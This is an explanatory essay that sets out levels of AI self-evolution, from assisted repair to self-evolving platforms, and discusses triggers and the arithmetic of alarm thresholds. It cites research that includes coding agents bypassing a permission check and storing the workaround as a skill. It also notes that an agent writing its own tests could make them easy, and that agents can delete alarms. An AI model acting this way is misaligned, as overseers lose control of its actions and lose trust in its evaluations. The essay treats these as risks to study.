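# Levels of self-evolution in AI systems: from assisted repair to self-evolving platforms, and where current systems sit

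## What does it mean for an AI system to change itself?

Self-evolution is a lasting change that an AI system makes, or helps to make, to the code, configuration or weights that govern its later behaviour. It ranges from a chatbot suggesting better wording for its own instructions, which an engineer then pastes in, to a program rewriting its own source code overnight and running the new version in the morning. These cases differ mainly in how much of the work people still do, and the four levels described later order systems on that basis. The levels form a working scale that combines several published ones.

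The literature is young and its terminology is inconsistent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, 74% of them from 2026, and finds that labels such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-evolve" are each used for very different ambitions. A few terms therefore need to be defined first.

### The parts of the system

A shop might use AI to handle complaints about late parcels. The core of this system is a language model, which takes in text and produces text, such as an apology to the customer. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that training has adjusted. Because of these weights, it can apologise in decent Portuguese even though nobody at the shop wrote a rule for Portuguese.

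The harness surrounds the model and consists of prompts, tools, memory, control code and stopping rules. Some researchers call it a "scaffold". At the shop, it includes a standing instruction to check the order number before offering money, and a tool that looks up where a parcel is. Configuration means the settings, such as a £50 limit on refunds or the choice of model. The model and harness together form an agent, a language model that runs in a loop, observing and acting through tools until it stops. The complaints agent reads a message, looks up the parcel, issues a refund, checks that the payment went through, and stops. Chen, Wang and Qu point out that a model called only once is not an agent, though it becomes one when run in a loop with tools and memory.

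*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the harness. A change can therefore target either one. Updating the weights is slow, takes a lot of computation and affects the agent's behaviour broadly. Editing the harness is usually faster and easier to reverse. The harness also consists largely of text and code, so an agent with the right permissions can edit it like any other file.

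Changing a system involves two more parts, an improver and an evaluator. The improver diagnoses faults, proposes changes and selects which to keep. At the shop, it might be a second program that reads the day's failed conversations and drafts a better instruction. The evaluator scores each proposed change, and can be a set of tests, a benchmark, a proof checker, another model or a person. The shop could test changes on two hundred old complaints for which the staff already know the right outcome. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats evaluation as one of the improver's own jobs, along with proposing, selecting and applying changes. Keeping it separate is useful in practice, because even a very inventive improver does harm if the evaluator lets bad changes through.

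### One turn of the cycle

Suppose some of the shop's customers start getting their refund twice. An attempt at change begins with a trigger, such as the number of double refunds passing a limit or a manager asking for a fix. The improver then diagnoses the problem by reading the logs. It finds that the payment tool sometimes times out, and that the agent then pays again without checking whether the first payment arrived. The improver then proposes a change, such as a few lines of harness code that check the account before any second payment.

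The evaluator runs the old complaints through the altered agent. It needs to include both the cases that went wrong and plenty that used to go right, since a repair can easily break something else. If the scores hold up, the new version replaces the one in use, a step called integration. If a different kind of complaint becomes more common a week later, the remedy is rollback, which means returning to the earlier version. This requires a person or some part of the system to have kept that version.

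OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) walks developers through a cycle of this kind. They build an agent that acts as a financial analyst, run it on synthetic company data and record traces, which are logs of what the agent did. They add feedback from people and from a model, then turn it into tests that anyone can rerun. A tool called HALO ranks the next changes to the harness, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, implements them. OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents* applies graders, tests and a retraining loop to an agent that drafts regulatory documents for pharmaceutical companies. The cycle is ordinary maintenance work, and a person or a machine can carry out any step.

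### Corrections that vanish and changes that stay

Much of what is called self-improvement never reaches integration. In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and rewrites it. The second draft may well be better, but the model and its prompt stay the same, so the weakness that spoiled the first draft is still there for the next question. Chen, Wang and Qu sort methods by how long their effects last. Refining an answer affects only the current task. Some systems adjust their weights while in use, and those updates last for a session. Changes to the harness accumulate indefinitely.

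A retained change must both outlast the task that produced it and shape later tasks. Liu and colleagues point out that keeping a repaired piece of work does not improve the agent unless the revision also changes something reusable, such as the weights or the harness. Stored transcripts do not qualify either if nothing ever reads them. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) likewise requires that an update have a persistent effect on how the agent acts.

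For doubtful cases, *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking what remains after a reset, in which the context is cleared, the environment is returned to its starting state, and an independent attempt begins. If a robot predicts that it is about to fail and backs up a step, it has corrected only the current attempt, because nothing of the correction remains after the reset. The robot has changed if it stores the recovery as a skill and uses it next week.

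One system can both repair its work on the current task and make changes that carry over to future tasks. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes ActionEngine, an agent that operates computer interfaces. Its Patcher component repairs faulty code within the current plan, while separate updates to the agent's memory persist across tasks. The Patcher's repairs make it accurate to say that the agent "fixes its own code", but they don't show whether it will do better on later tasks.

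### Where the "self" ends

A coding assistant changes itself when it edits the prompts or tools it will use on its next job. Fixing a bug in someone else's program does not change the assistant, even if the repair lasts for years, because it will approach its next job exactly as before. Both cases might involve the same skills, the same sort of bug and a nearly identical patch.

Whether a component belongs to the working system or to the machinery that improves it therefore depends on what the component does, whatever it is made of. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) applies this rule to robots, sorting components by whether the system uses them to carry out tasks. A world model (a learned simulation of the robot's surroundings) is part of the working robot if the robot uses it to plan movements, but part of the improvement machinery if it is used only to train the robot, even if the software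 is the same.

An agent with frozen weights can still change itself, because its behaviour comes from the weights and the harness together, the pair (θ, Σ). In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), the language model stays frozen and the system may change only the text that the model reads. New text produces new behaviour on the next task, which is enough for self-evolution. The objection that such an agent has not really changed is still partly right. Under a fixed budget of requests, the robot agent learned to use its requests economically. This tied the improved text to the particular executor that acts on it, so the gain belonged to the text and the executor together.

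Definitions differ on how much of the changing the system must do itself. Gao and colleagues require a self-evolving agent to have some mechanism for exploring or starting to learn on its own, although they describe full autonomy as an aspiration and set no rigid threshold. The definition at the top of this section is looser because it includes the phrase "or helps to make", which covers a chatbot whose suggestion an engineer pastes in.

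It is harder to say whether a system changed itself when the "system" is an organisation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) described a new coding model as the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself". According to details quoted in Futurism's *Creation Myth*, the team used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called the headline "Codex built itself" an overstatement, since other software firms already used AI for similar tasks.

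Both descriptions are defensible because they define the system differently. If the system is one running copy of the model, OpenAI described early versions helping people to produce a later one, which falls short of a program rewriting itself. But the system plainly did help to change itself if it includes the Codex team and its models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* fits this wider definition. Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026, while people still supplied the goals.

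If the boundary of the "self" is wide enough to include the employees, ordinary processes also count as self-change, such as a factory making spare parts for its own lathes. The claim that a system changes itself is therefore informative only with an account of who did what. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reaches much the same position in its discussion of risk. Improvement can feed further improvement through a combination of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, without any single AI rewriting itself, but anyone who calls this process autonomous has to specify how much people do and where they do it.

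### Self-evolution and recursive self-improvement

These ideas are older than language models. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out a mathematical version, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is better than leaving the code alone. It cannot make an improvement without such a proof, however good the improvement is. Since the 1990s, software engineers have worked on something more modest, self-adaptive software. *Review on Requirements Modeling and Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2017) quotes an early definition by Laddaga, in which such software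 evaluates its own behaviour and changes it when it falls short. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, describes the usual design, in which a managing system monitors the managed system that does the work, analyses the situation, plans a change and executes it.

That split between a part that works and a part that adapts it also shows what recursive self-improvement adds. Han and colleagues use a robot that is learning to grasp. If it updates its grasping from failed attempts, it has evolved. Suppose it also detects that its training data contain too few cases of objects slipping, changes how it gathers data, and keeps the new procedure for later training. Now it has changed the process that produces its improvements. In symbols, lightly adapted:

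xₜ₊₁ = U(xₜ, Dₜ; φₜ)

φₜ₊₁ = R(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

Here x is what the robot has learned to do, φ is the improver, and D is the experience from round t. U is the update the improver makes to the robot, and R is whatever revises the improver. If the improver is fixed, only x changes from round to round.

A revised improver can be worse than the original, so Han and colleagues separate the claim that a system revises its improver and keeps using the revision from the claim that the revision leads to larger gains afterwards. Recursive self-improvement, as the term is used here, requires those larger gains. An agent that solves 40% of its tasks, then 45%, then 50%, all under the same improver, shows steady self-evolution but not recursive self-improvement. To show recursion, someone would have to give the same 40% agent to the old improver and the new one, with equal budgets, and find on independent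 tests that the new one improves the agent more.

Many systems with ambitious names would not qualify. Chen, Ge and colleagues found that several methods called recursive self-improvement reuse better harnesses or skill libraries, but their updater never changes. *Hyperagents* (2026) reports that most self-improving designs rely on a fixed improver. It also describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code but gets its instructions for self-improvement from a fixed step that its designers wrote by hand. The agent can still become better at improving itself, because a better coder is also better at editing its own code. This depends on the tests measuring the same skill that self-modification requires, so an agent that learned to grade essays would not get better at modifying itself in this way.

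Writers also disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says the field has not reached that point. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, require only that gains strengthen the capacity for later gains. They find that existing systems do this in limited settings, but find no evidence of unrestricted or reliably accelerating progress. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a scale that Yampolskiy proposed in 2015. The scale begins with self-modification alone, which need not improve anything (some computer viruses rewrite themselves without performing better), and ends with "strong" recursive self-improvement, in which the system's ability to improve itself also improves. As of July 2026, according to that paper,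 no deployed system had convincingly reached that level.

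## What separates one level from the next?

Suppose a company uses an agent to read invoices. The agent extracts the supplier, amount and due date from each PDF and writes them into a ledger, which other software uses to schedule payments. At the end of March, one supplier switches to American billing software, and its dates change from day-first to month-first. The agent stops with an error at 04/17/2026 because there is no seventeenth month, but it reads 04/03/2026 as 4 March when the supplier means 3 April. Of the thirty dates in April, 18 cause an error, 11 are misread without an error, and 4 April is read correctly because its day and month are the same number.

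A system's level depends on five things: who starts a change, who approves it, how much of the system it may alter, whether the system can change the mechanism that improves it, and whether the change lasts.

Most of these questions predate language models. *The Vision of Self-Evolving Computing Systems* (Weyns, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) cites taxonomies from 2001 and 2005 that classify software changes by when, where, how and why they happen, what changes, and who makes the change. For self-improving AI, *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) considers how long a change persists, what the system may modify, and how much of the loop runs without outside intervention. It warns that these three dimensions "need not increase together", which is a weakness of any scheme that ranks systems on a single scale.

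The scale is a working synthesis of published ones. Levels 1 to 4 describe degrees of self-evolution, and level 0 is for systems that do not change themselves. The closest published scale, in *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026), has five grades inspired by the levels of driving automation. Its top grade depends on how many domains the improvement works in, whereas level 4 here depends on how much of a live platform takes part.

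| Level | Who starts a change? | Who approves each change? | What may the system change? | Can it change its improver? | Does the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: fixed system | People | People | Nothing | No | The system makes none |
| 1: assisted repair | A person or an alarm | A person, every time | Nothing directly; it drafts changes | No | Only if a person applies it |
| 2: closed-loop component repair | Usually a monitor | Automated tests, under rules that people set beforehand | One bounded part | No | Yes, unless a rollback removes it |
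| 3: self-referential agent | The agent, or a person who starts a long run | Usually automated tests | Its own code | In some designs, partly or wholly | Yes, and the changed agent can make the next change |
| 4: self-evolving platform | The live platform | The platform's own checks, within limits that people set | Many components and the data they share | Yes | Yes, across components |

Level 0 is the most common level. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents*, Fang, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that most agent systems kept the configuration their designers gave them after deployment. Developers may still update a Level 0 system every week, but the system contributes nothing to the updates.

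The levels are based on how a system changes, and a high level is not evidence of a good result. Gong and colleagues compare two coding agents that both bypass a permission check. One keeps nothing from the episode, so it has not evolved. The other has evolved for the worse, because it stores the workaround as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and applies it in later jobs.

### Who starts a change and who approves it

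Who starts a change is a poor way to tell the lower levels apart. An alarm can trigger an assisted repair, and researchers start most of the experiments in which agents rewrite themselves. Who starts a change matters more at level 4, because a platform that changes only when an engineer orders it is still a tool for engineers, however much code it can alter.

Level 2 begins when a person no longer approves each change. A manager who writes the rule "deploy any parser patch that passes all the tests" has approved a policy rather than each patch, and the loop is closed from then on. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* draws the line in the same place, crediting a system with proposing, applying or validating changes only if it does so "without per-update human intervention".

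In some designs, a single decision separates one level from the next. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) describes a repair loop for the software that moves data between systems. Before the loop applies a remedy, a policy gate decides whether a person must confirm it. If the remedy is a lasting change to the code, the software works at level 1 when the gate requires an engineer's confirmation and at level 2 when it doesn't.

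A system's account permissions are a better guide than its product description to whether people must approve its changes. Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026), in *AskALCF*, call their system "self-improving". It answers questions from users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory, diagnoses its own bad answers and drafts corrections to the documents it draws on. But the account it runs under cannot merge those corrections, so the documents' owners must approve each one. That puts it at level 1. Jiang and colleagues report that none of its drafts had yet reached the live system.

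One product can also sit at two levels at once. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) describe a platform they built to repair deployed agents from records of their failures. Their rule lets a change go live without a person only if the platform can restore the old version without seeking a new approval and its evaluator's measured agreement with a trusted reference meets a set minimum.

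Under this rule, edits to prompts, tool definitions and skills can go live unattended. Weight updates need human sign-off because their evaluator is a type of learned judge that can fail without any visible error, although the platform can easily restore old weights. If either measurement is missing, the platform blocks the change and records the reason, so a person can see what is waiting. The platform therefore runs a closed loop for prompts and offers assisted repair for weights. It makes more sense to assign a level to each type of change than to a company's whole product.

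### What the system may change

The step from level 2 to level 3 is easier to see in symbols. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* describes the complete system at step t as a state with five parts:

xₜ = (Mₜ, Hₜ, Dₜ, Tₜ, Impₜ)

M is the model and H the harness. D is the data system, which turns the agent's experience into material for training and testing, and T is the trainer, which uses that material to update the weights. Imp is the improver. One round of change is then

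xₜ₊₁ = Impₜ(xₜ)

Imp carries out the whole cycle, from diagnosis to integration, so the improver includes the evaluator. The equations from Han and colleagues shown earlier give the improver its own symbol and update rule. In this notation, the improver is part of the state it acts on, and a single equation can cover every level.

At level 0 nothing happens between one step and the next, so xₜ₊₁ = xₜ. At level 1 the system produces a candidate, x′, and a person decides whether xₜ₊₁ will be x′ or the old xₜ. (The equation has no term for this person, which is why the approval question has to stand beside it.) At level 2 the system adopts the candidate itself, but only one bounded part may differ, such as a single file in H, and

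Impₜ₊₁ = Impₜ

At level 3 that last equation no longer has to hold. Imp can be among the things that Imp edits, and the consequence appears one round later:

xₜ₊₂ = Impₜ₊₁(xₜ₊₁)

A level 2 system and a level 3 system may have identical parsers after a single repair, but they differ in how they will make the next repair. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes a progression from a fixed loop that edits other things, to agents that modify themselves, to systems that improve the modification process.

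Level 3 includes agents whose official improver is fixed because, when an agent carries out its own edits, its harness is part of the improver. The improver can be written as Impₜ = F(M, Hₜ), where F is the fixed procedure around the agent. Editing H then changes Imp while F stays fixed. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, in which F includes the fixed instruction step mentioned earlier and the rules for keeping old agents and choosing which one to modify next, which the agents can't edit. *Hyperagents* moves more of F into the editable program, including the part that decides what to change, but in its main experiments the choice of parent and the evaluation remain outside that program. A claim that an agent "can edit its improver" is therefore incomplete without a list of the parts it can edit.

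Some changes that look like edits to the improver only carry out its existing rules. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) describes a system that edits its own configuration file to block any category in which people accept fewer than 20% of its proposals. This changes its later proposals but not the 20% rule. Han and colleagues likewise treat a robot that accumulates statistics under an unchanged training procedure as executing that procedure. The robot would change the procedure only by making a revision that it retains and uses in later learning.

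Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, would treat a new retry count or temperature schedule (a plan for how random the model's output should be) as weak evidence that a coding agent had redesigned itself. A new way of editing files or a new procedure for ranking candidate patches would be stronger evidence, because it changes the structure of the work. The boundary is not sharp, and a new retry count that triples the number of successful repairs might matter more than a new ranking procedure that has no effect.

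The scope question and the improver question can also point to different levels. For example, a separate, fixed repair program might have permission to edit an agent's prompts, tools and memory together. It edits more than one part, so it doesn't exactly match the description of level 2. Such a system still belongs at level 2, with a note about its breadth, because the repair program can't revise its own methods.

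At level 4, the state must expand to include several agents, the data they share and the alarms that monitor them, all while the system is in use. *MOSS* (2026) lists what makes this harder than a benchmark experiment: the codebase is large, there is no clean score to optimize, and users' traffic and stored data must survive the change. A coding agent that rewrites all of its own code between test runs meets none of these conditions, so it stays at level 3.

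Level 4 also draws on the older vision of self-evolving software. Weyns and colleagues distinguish changes that designers anticipated from those they did not, such as a new goal or a fault outside the conditions they built the system for. Existing systems could adapt to anticipated changes, but people had to redesign the software to handle unanticipated ones. Weyns and colleagues proposed replacing this manual redesign with an engine that would experiment in a sandbox and evolve the system's architecture. Level 4 adds the requirement that the platform can change its improver too.

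### The invoice agent at each level

At level 0, the agent keeps getting dates wrong until someone in accounts complains and a developer, with no help from the agent, rewrites the parser, the code that reads dates from text.

At level 1, the developer or an alarm hands the agent its error log, and the agent drafts a patch. The obvious patch is a fallback that reads the month first whenever reading the day first gives an impossible date. This removes all 18 errors but doesn't fix the 11 dates that were misread without causing an error, because a date like 04/03/2026 is still read as 4 March. A careful developer may notice this and ask for a rule that reads every date from this supplier with the month first, but a hurried one may miss it. Either way, the parser doesn't change until the developer applies a patch.

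At level 2, nobody reads the patch. A monitor detects that errors from this supplier have passed a limit, and a repair program writes the same fallback and tests the altered parser on three hundred old invoices with known dates. All of them pass, which shows that the patch has not broken the other suppliers' dates, but none uses the new format. The patch goes live, the error count falls to zero and the monitor records a successful repair. A bill due on 12 April is now in the payment queue for 4 December, and nobody notices until the supplier telephones.

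A level 2 system can have better tests than this one, but its designers must supply them because the repair program can't improve its own tests. If another supplier switches formats in June, the program will repeat the same steps and make the same mistake.

At level 3 the agent can also edit the repair routine. Reviewing its past repairs, it finds one that passed every test but still needed a correction, so it rewrites the routine to put format tests first. Before changing the parser, the agent must now collect recent invoices from the supplier and look for dates that can be read only one way. The 17 in 04/17/2026 can only be a day, so the month comes first, and the agent writes tests that require the same order for 04/03/2026. It writes a patch only after writing these tests, which the simple fallback fails. In the notation, the parser patch changes H and the new routine changes Imp. When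 the June supplier switches formats, the agent gets the ambiguous dates right on the first attempt.

However, by writing its own tests, the agent has also changed part of the evaluator that judges its work. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) classes a change to the evaluator separately from a change to the improver. The distinction matters here because an agent that writes its own tests could write easy ones. The company should keep the three hundred old invoices, and a new set whose dates staff have checked, where the agent cannot edit them.

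At level 4, the platform looks for causes and effects beyond the parser. It traces the wrong dates forward and finds that a payment agent and a cash-forecasting agent have both used them. It also finds that the shared data schema, the agreed layout of the ledger's records, stores dates as plain text, which leaves each agent to interpret them for itself. The platform changes the schema to store dates in an unambiguous format and keep a note of the original wording. It then converts the existing records, updates the payment and forecasting agents to read the new field, and adds an alarm for any due date earlier than its invoice. It also revises its own improver so that every later repair starts by checking which other agents use the affected data.

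The order of these steps matters because payments continue throughout. If the schema changes an hour before the payment agent does, the agent can't read any due dates for that hour. Rollback is also harder than at level 2, where the company can restore one old file. Here it has to restore the schema, records, alarms and agents to versions that work together. Wang and Qi point out that, for single agents, even a perfect rollback leaves some effects in place. Here, those effects include payments that have already left the bank.

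## What starts a change?

An improver, however good, can work only on faults that a trigger detects. At level 2, a count of errors from one supplier triggered the invoice agent's repair, and only the 18 impossible dates added to that count. If the supplier had sent only dates like 04/03/2026, which cause no error, the repair program would never have started.

Andersson, de Lemos and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling Dimensions of Self-Adaptive Software Systems*, classified the causes of change in software that adapts itself. The cause can lie inside the system or in its surroundings, and the system can respond to an event or act at set times. They also separated changes by how far the designers had anticipated them. Their example is a program that collects share prices from several websites. The designers foresee that a website will sometimes fail, so they build in a response. They can plan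 for an upgrade to the web server, though a person will probably have to help with it. They have not planned for users wanting weather forecasts instead of share prices.

The table below divides triggers more finely. Any level can use any trigger, so the last column lists only the levels that rely on each one most.

| Trigger | How the system detects it | Who sets it | Main levels |
|---|---|---|---|
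| Crash or failed test | An error message or a failed build | The developers who wrote the tests | 1, 2 |
| Reported vulnerability | A security scan or an outside report | Security staff, researchers or a scanning tool | 1 |
| Falling metric | A count or rate passes a limit | Usually people, though some agents write their own monitors | 1, 2, 4 |
| User's correction | A comparison of the output with what the user kept | Users, often without knowing it | 1 |
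| Missing capability | Repeated failure at one kind of task, or input the system has no way to use | Designers set the condition and the system recognises the case | 3, 4 |
| New model or changed dependency | A new version appears | Outside suppliers, or the company's own model team | 1, 4 |
| Schedule | A clock | People | 1, 2 |
| Open-ended search | Nothing to detect; each round follows the last | The people who start the run and set its budget | 3 |

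### Triggers with a fault and triggers without one

A failed build is the easiest trigger to act on, because something is certainly wrong and the latest change is usually the cause. *How My Agents Self-Heal in Production* (Suresh, 2026) describes a pipeline at the software company LangChain that passes the error log and the latest change directly to a coding agent. The agent drafts a repair for a person to review.

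A vulnerability is harder to detect, since the software may run normally and pass every test until someone attacks it. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases AI Agent Security Tool for Research Preview* (2026), OpenAI's Codex Security searches code for such flaws and offers patches for developers to accept. Such a patch changes an AI system only if the flaw is in that system's own code.

Users' corrections are plentiful but ambiguous. Tax AI, which OpenAI and Thrive Holdings built for a network of accounting firms, drafts tax returns that accountants then correct. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani et al., 2026) explains that a figure may change because Tax AI misread a document, the accountant preferred a different treatment, or the tax software carried over a value from the previous year. The system therefore compares each draft with the filed return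 and groups similar differences. A group becomes a repair task only after review. In one example, accountants repeatedly fill in the number of days a property was let at a fair rent, a field Tax AI keeps missing. Corrections don't reveal errors that the accountant also misses.

A new model can start a change even when nothing has failed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company retunes Claude Code, its coding agent, before each model release because every model behaves slightly differently. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so in April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

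Dependencies, the outside software packages a program relies on, change far more often than models do. At Elastic, a search software company, a bot called Renovate compares Elastic's dependencies with the latest published versions and requests an update when a newer one appears. In about six months, its requests updated 41% of the dependencies. They also swamped the team with reviews, because each new version triggered another request.

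A schedule can start a change without any event. Ramp, a financial software company, at first had an agent test its spreadsheet product every night. The agent found several real bugs a day. But it had no particular problem to investigate, so it read the same files and ran the same tests each time, and missed bugs that arose only in narrow circumstances.

Ramp then switched to monitors. An agent now reads each code change and writes monitors for it. An alert from a monitor starts another agent, which reproduces the fault and drafts a fix. The new design caught 40 bugs in its first week. That may not be many more than the nightly agent found, but the monitors caught each bug within minutes of a user running into it.

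Open-ended search does not need a fault to start a change. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) contrasts reflection, in which a model diagnoses a failure and proposes a revision, with evolutionary algorithms, which generate variants and keep those that score well. The Darwin Gödel Machine searches in a similar way to these algorithms. Once researchers start a run, fixed rules choose an agent to modify in each round, and the end of one round triggers the next. Because there is no fault whose repair would end the run, people have to decide how much computation to use.

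### The arithmetic of a threshold

A falling metric is harder to act on than a crash because healthy software also produces errors. Suppose a component normally fails on 2% of requests, a monitor checks 500 fresh requests every hour, and repair starts at 20 errors. The expected number is 10, so 20 looks like clear evidence of a fault. It is also just above the limit that a standard quality-control chart would set. The formula in NCSS's *P Charts* adds a multiple, usually three, of the standard deviation to the average rate:

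0.02 + 3 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 500) ≈ 0.0388

That is 19.4 errors in 500 requests. If requests fail independently of each other, the number of errors X follows a binomial distribution. The chance that a healthy component reaches the threshold at one check is

P(X ≥ 20) = Σ C(500, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0031

where the sum runs from k = 20 to k = 500. The chance of a false alarm is therefore about 0.3% per check. But a 30-day month has 720 checks, and 720 × 0.0031 ≈ 2.2, so a component with nothing wrong with it starts about two repairs a month.

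Raising the threshold to 25 errors almost eliminates these false alarms. The table shows what it costs when the error rate really has risen.

| True error rate | Chance of an alarm per check, threshold 20 | Average wait | Chance of an alarm per check, threshold 25 | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (healthy) | 0.31% | 13 days | 0.004% | 3 years |
| 3% | 12% | 8 hours | 1% | 4 days |
| 4% | 53% | 2 hours | 15% | 6.6 hours |

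If the error rate doubles to 4% for a single check, the monitor misses the fault 47% of the time at the lower threshold and 85% at the higher one. A smaller fault that raises the rate to 3% can last for days before the monitor at the higher threshold starts a repair.

Engineers describe this trade-off with precision and recall. Google's *How to alert on SLOs* (service-level objectives, or reliability targets) defines precision as the fraction of alarms that indicate a real event, and recall as the fraction of real events that produce an alarm. If the component develops one real fault a month and the monitor eventually catches it, the threshold of 20 gives a precision of about a third.

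The effect of a false alarm depends on the level. At level 1, an engineer loses some time looking at a healthy component. At level 2, the repair program patches that component, and the patch appears to work. The 20 errors that triggered the alarm were a fluke, so the next 500 requests will probably contain about 10 errors whether the patch does anything or not. The monitor then records a successful repair, and the system keeps a change it didn't need.

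One remedy is to wait for a second bad check before starting a repair. With the threshold at 20, two in a row would happen by chance about once in twelve years, and a fault that doubled the error rate would take 5.4 hours to detect on average. Raising the threshold to 25 instead would give more false alarms and slower detection in this example. However, waiting for a second check delays the response to a total outage by an hour, and an intermittent fault may never produce two bad checks in a row. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* lists poor recall and slow detection as the drawbacks of requiring an error rate to persist. *AEL* (2026) uses a similar rule for an agent that can rewrite its planning code. A language model writes a new planner only after several failing windows in a row, three by default, although this feature is off in the main configuration.

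These figures all assume that requests fail independently, but often they don't. When an outside service goes down, many requests fail together, and a healthy component can reach the threshold far more often than twice a month. Suresh's pipeline faces this problem after every release. It sorts errors into types, uses the previous week to estimate how many of each type to expect in the next hour, and flags any count that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. With 40 types of error, the test could flag as many as two per release by chance. It also can't distinguish a bad release from an outage elsewhere, so a second agent must link the error to a specific line of the new code before the repair starts.

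False alarms also increase with the number of monitors. Ramp's agents wrote more than a thousand monitors, about one for every 75 lines of code. At the 0.31% rate above, a thousand monitors would produce about 75 false alarms a day. Ramp found that its generated monitors had bad thresholds and that ordinary use of the product set off many alerts, most of them false. An agent now assesses each alert first and adjusts or deletes the monitor if it judges the alert to be noise.

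So although an engineer must review every change to Ramp's code, the agent has some control over what starts its own work. This saves people a tedious job. But an agent that mistakes a real fault for noise can delete the alarm that would catch it next time. Ramp advises teams to keep some monitors they wrote themselves.

### Recognising an unmet need

A missing capability also causes failures, though there may be no bug to fix. *Position* (2026) gives the examples of an unfamiliar file format and an unreliable interface to another program. An agent may get around the problem by reasoning at length each time it comes up, but the paper argues that it is better to learn the solution once and reuse it. The change starts when the problem recurs, because a single unfamiliar file hardly justifies a lasting change.

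*Towards AGI A Pragmatic Approach Towards Self Evolving Agent* (2026) turns this into a rule. The agent first tries to build itself a tool. If it keeps failing even with the tool, so that

E[r(τ, a)] < ε

the system moves on to a heavier change, such as further training. Here r is the reward that agent a earns on task τ, E is the expected value, and ε is the limit below which the system counts the agent as failing.

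Both rules start a change only after a failure at a task that someone has already set. *Self-Evolving Software Agents* (Robol and Giorgini, 2026) describes an agent that can also find goals nobody gave it. The agent has a conventional reasoning loop, in which it updates its beliefs about the world, chooses between goals and carries out plans. An evolution module that uses a language model runs alongside this loop. The module starts when the agent perceives something it cannot interpret or use with its current knowledge and goals. It then writes new goals, ways of reasoning and executable actions. The agent tries them, keeps those that succeed and discards the rest.

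Robol and Giorgini tested a prototype agent alongside other agents in a simulated world inspired by the software environment Deliveroo.js. The agent began with a written description of this world and a minimal set of commands, but no goals. It found workable goals and wrote code to pursue them, but was less good at carrying successful behaviours forward. It also became less robust as the environment grew more complex.

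The experiment suggests that this kind of trigger can work, but Robol and Giorgini report no success rates to show how often, and no comparison with an agent that lacked the module. The written description may also have made useful goals fairly easy to find. In a richer environment, much of what an agent perceives will be useless to it, and a module that starts work on everything unfamiliar would also produce false alarms.

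### Faults that nobody anticipated

Most of these triggers depend on a condition someone wrote in advance. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023) describes exactly where such conditions stop applying. A system's operational design domain is the set of working points (u, c) that satisfy the requirements and constraints its designers had in mind, where c is the context and u is the system's usefulness in that context.

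Their example is a network of battery-powered sensors that can deliver 30 packets of data a second when interference is low and 10 when it is high. If interference rises, the software can increase the transmission power and stay inside the domain. But if the users want 40 packets a second, no power setting is enough, and the network needs a part it doesn't have.

In that case the users announce the new requirement. An unannounced change is harder to detect, because nobody has told the monitor what to look for. Weyns and colleagues propose anomaly detection, which looks for data unlike what the system normally receives and so needs no description of the fault. In their imagined city transport system, it detects that dirty lenses are spoiling the cameras' images. Language models may help. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers methods that detect anomalies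 from the meaning and position of words in a system's text records.

A robot can also compare its predictions with what happens. In *Self-evolving Embodied AI*, Feng, Wang and Zhu (2026) propose that a robot revise its model of its own body when its expected and actual physical states disagree, and revise its evaluation criteria when its test results persistently differ from its behaviour in the world. They say that no existing system combines all the kinds of change they propose.

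Anomalies and faults are different things, though. A public holiday produces unusual traffic without anything being broken. The misread invoice dates are a fault, but an anomaly detector that checked only the dates would miss them, because 4 March looks as ordinary as 3 April.

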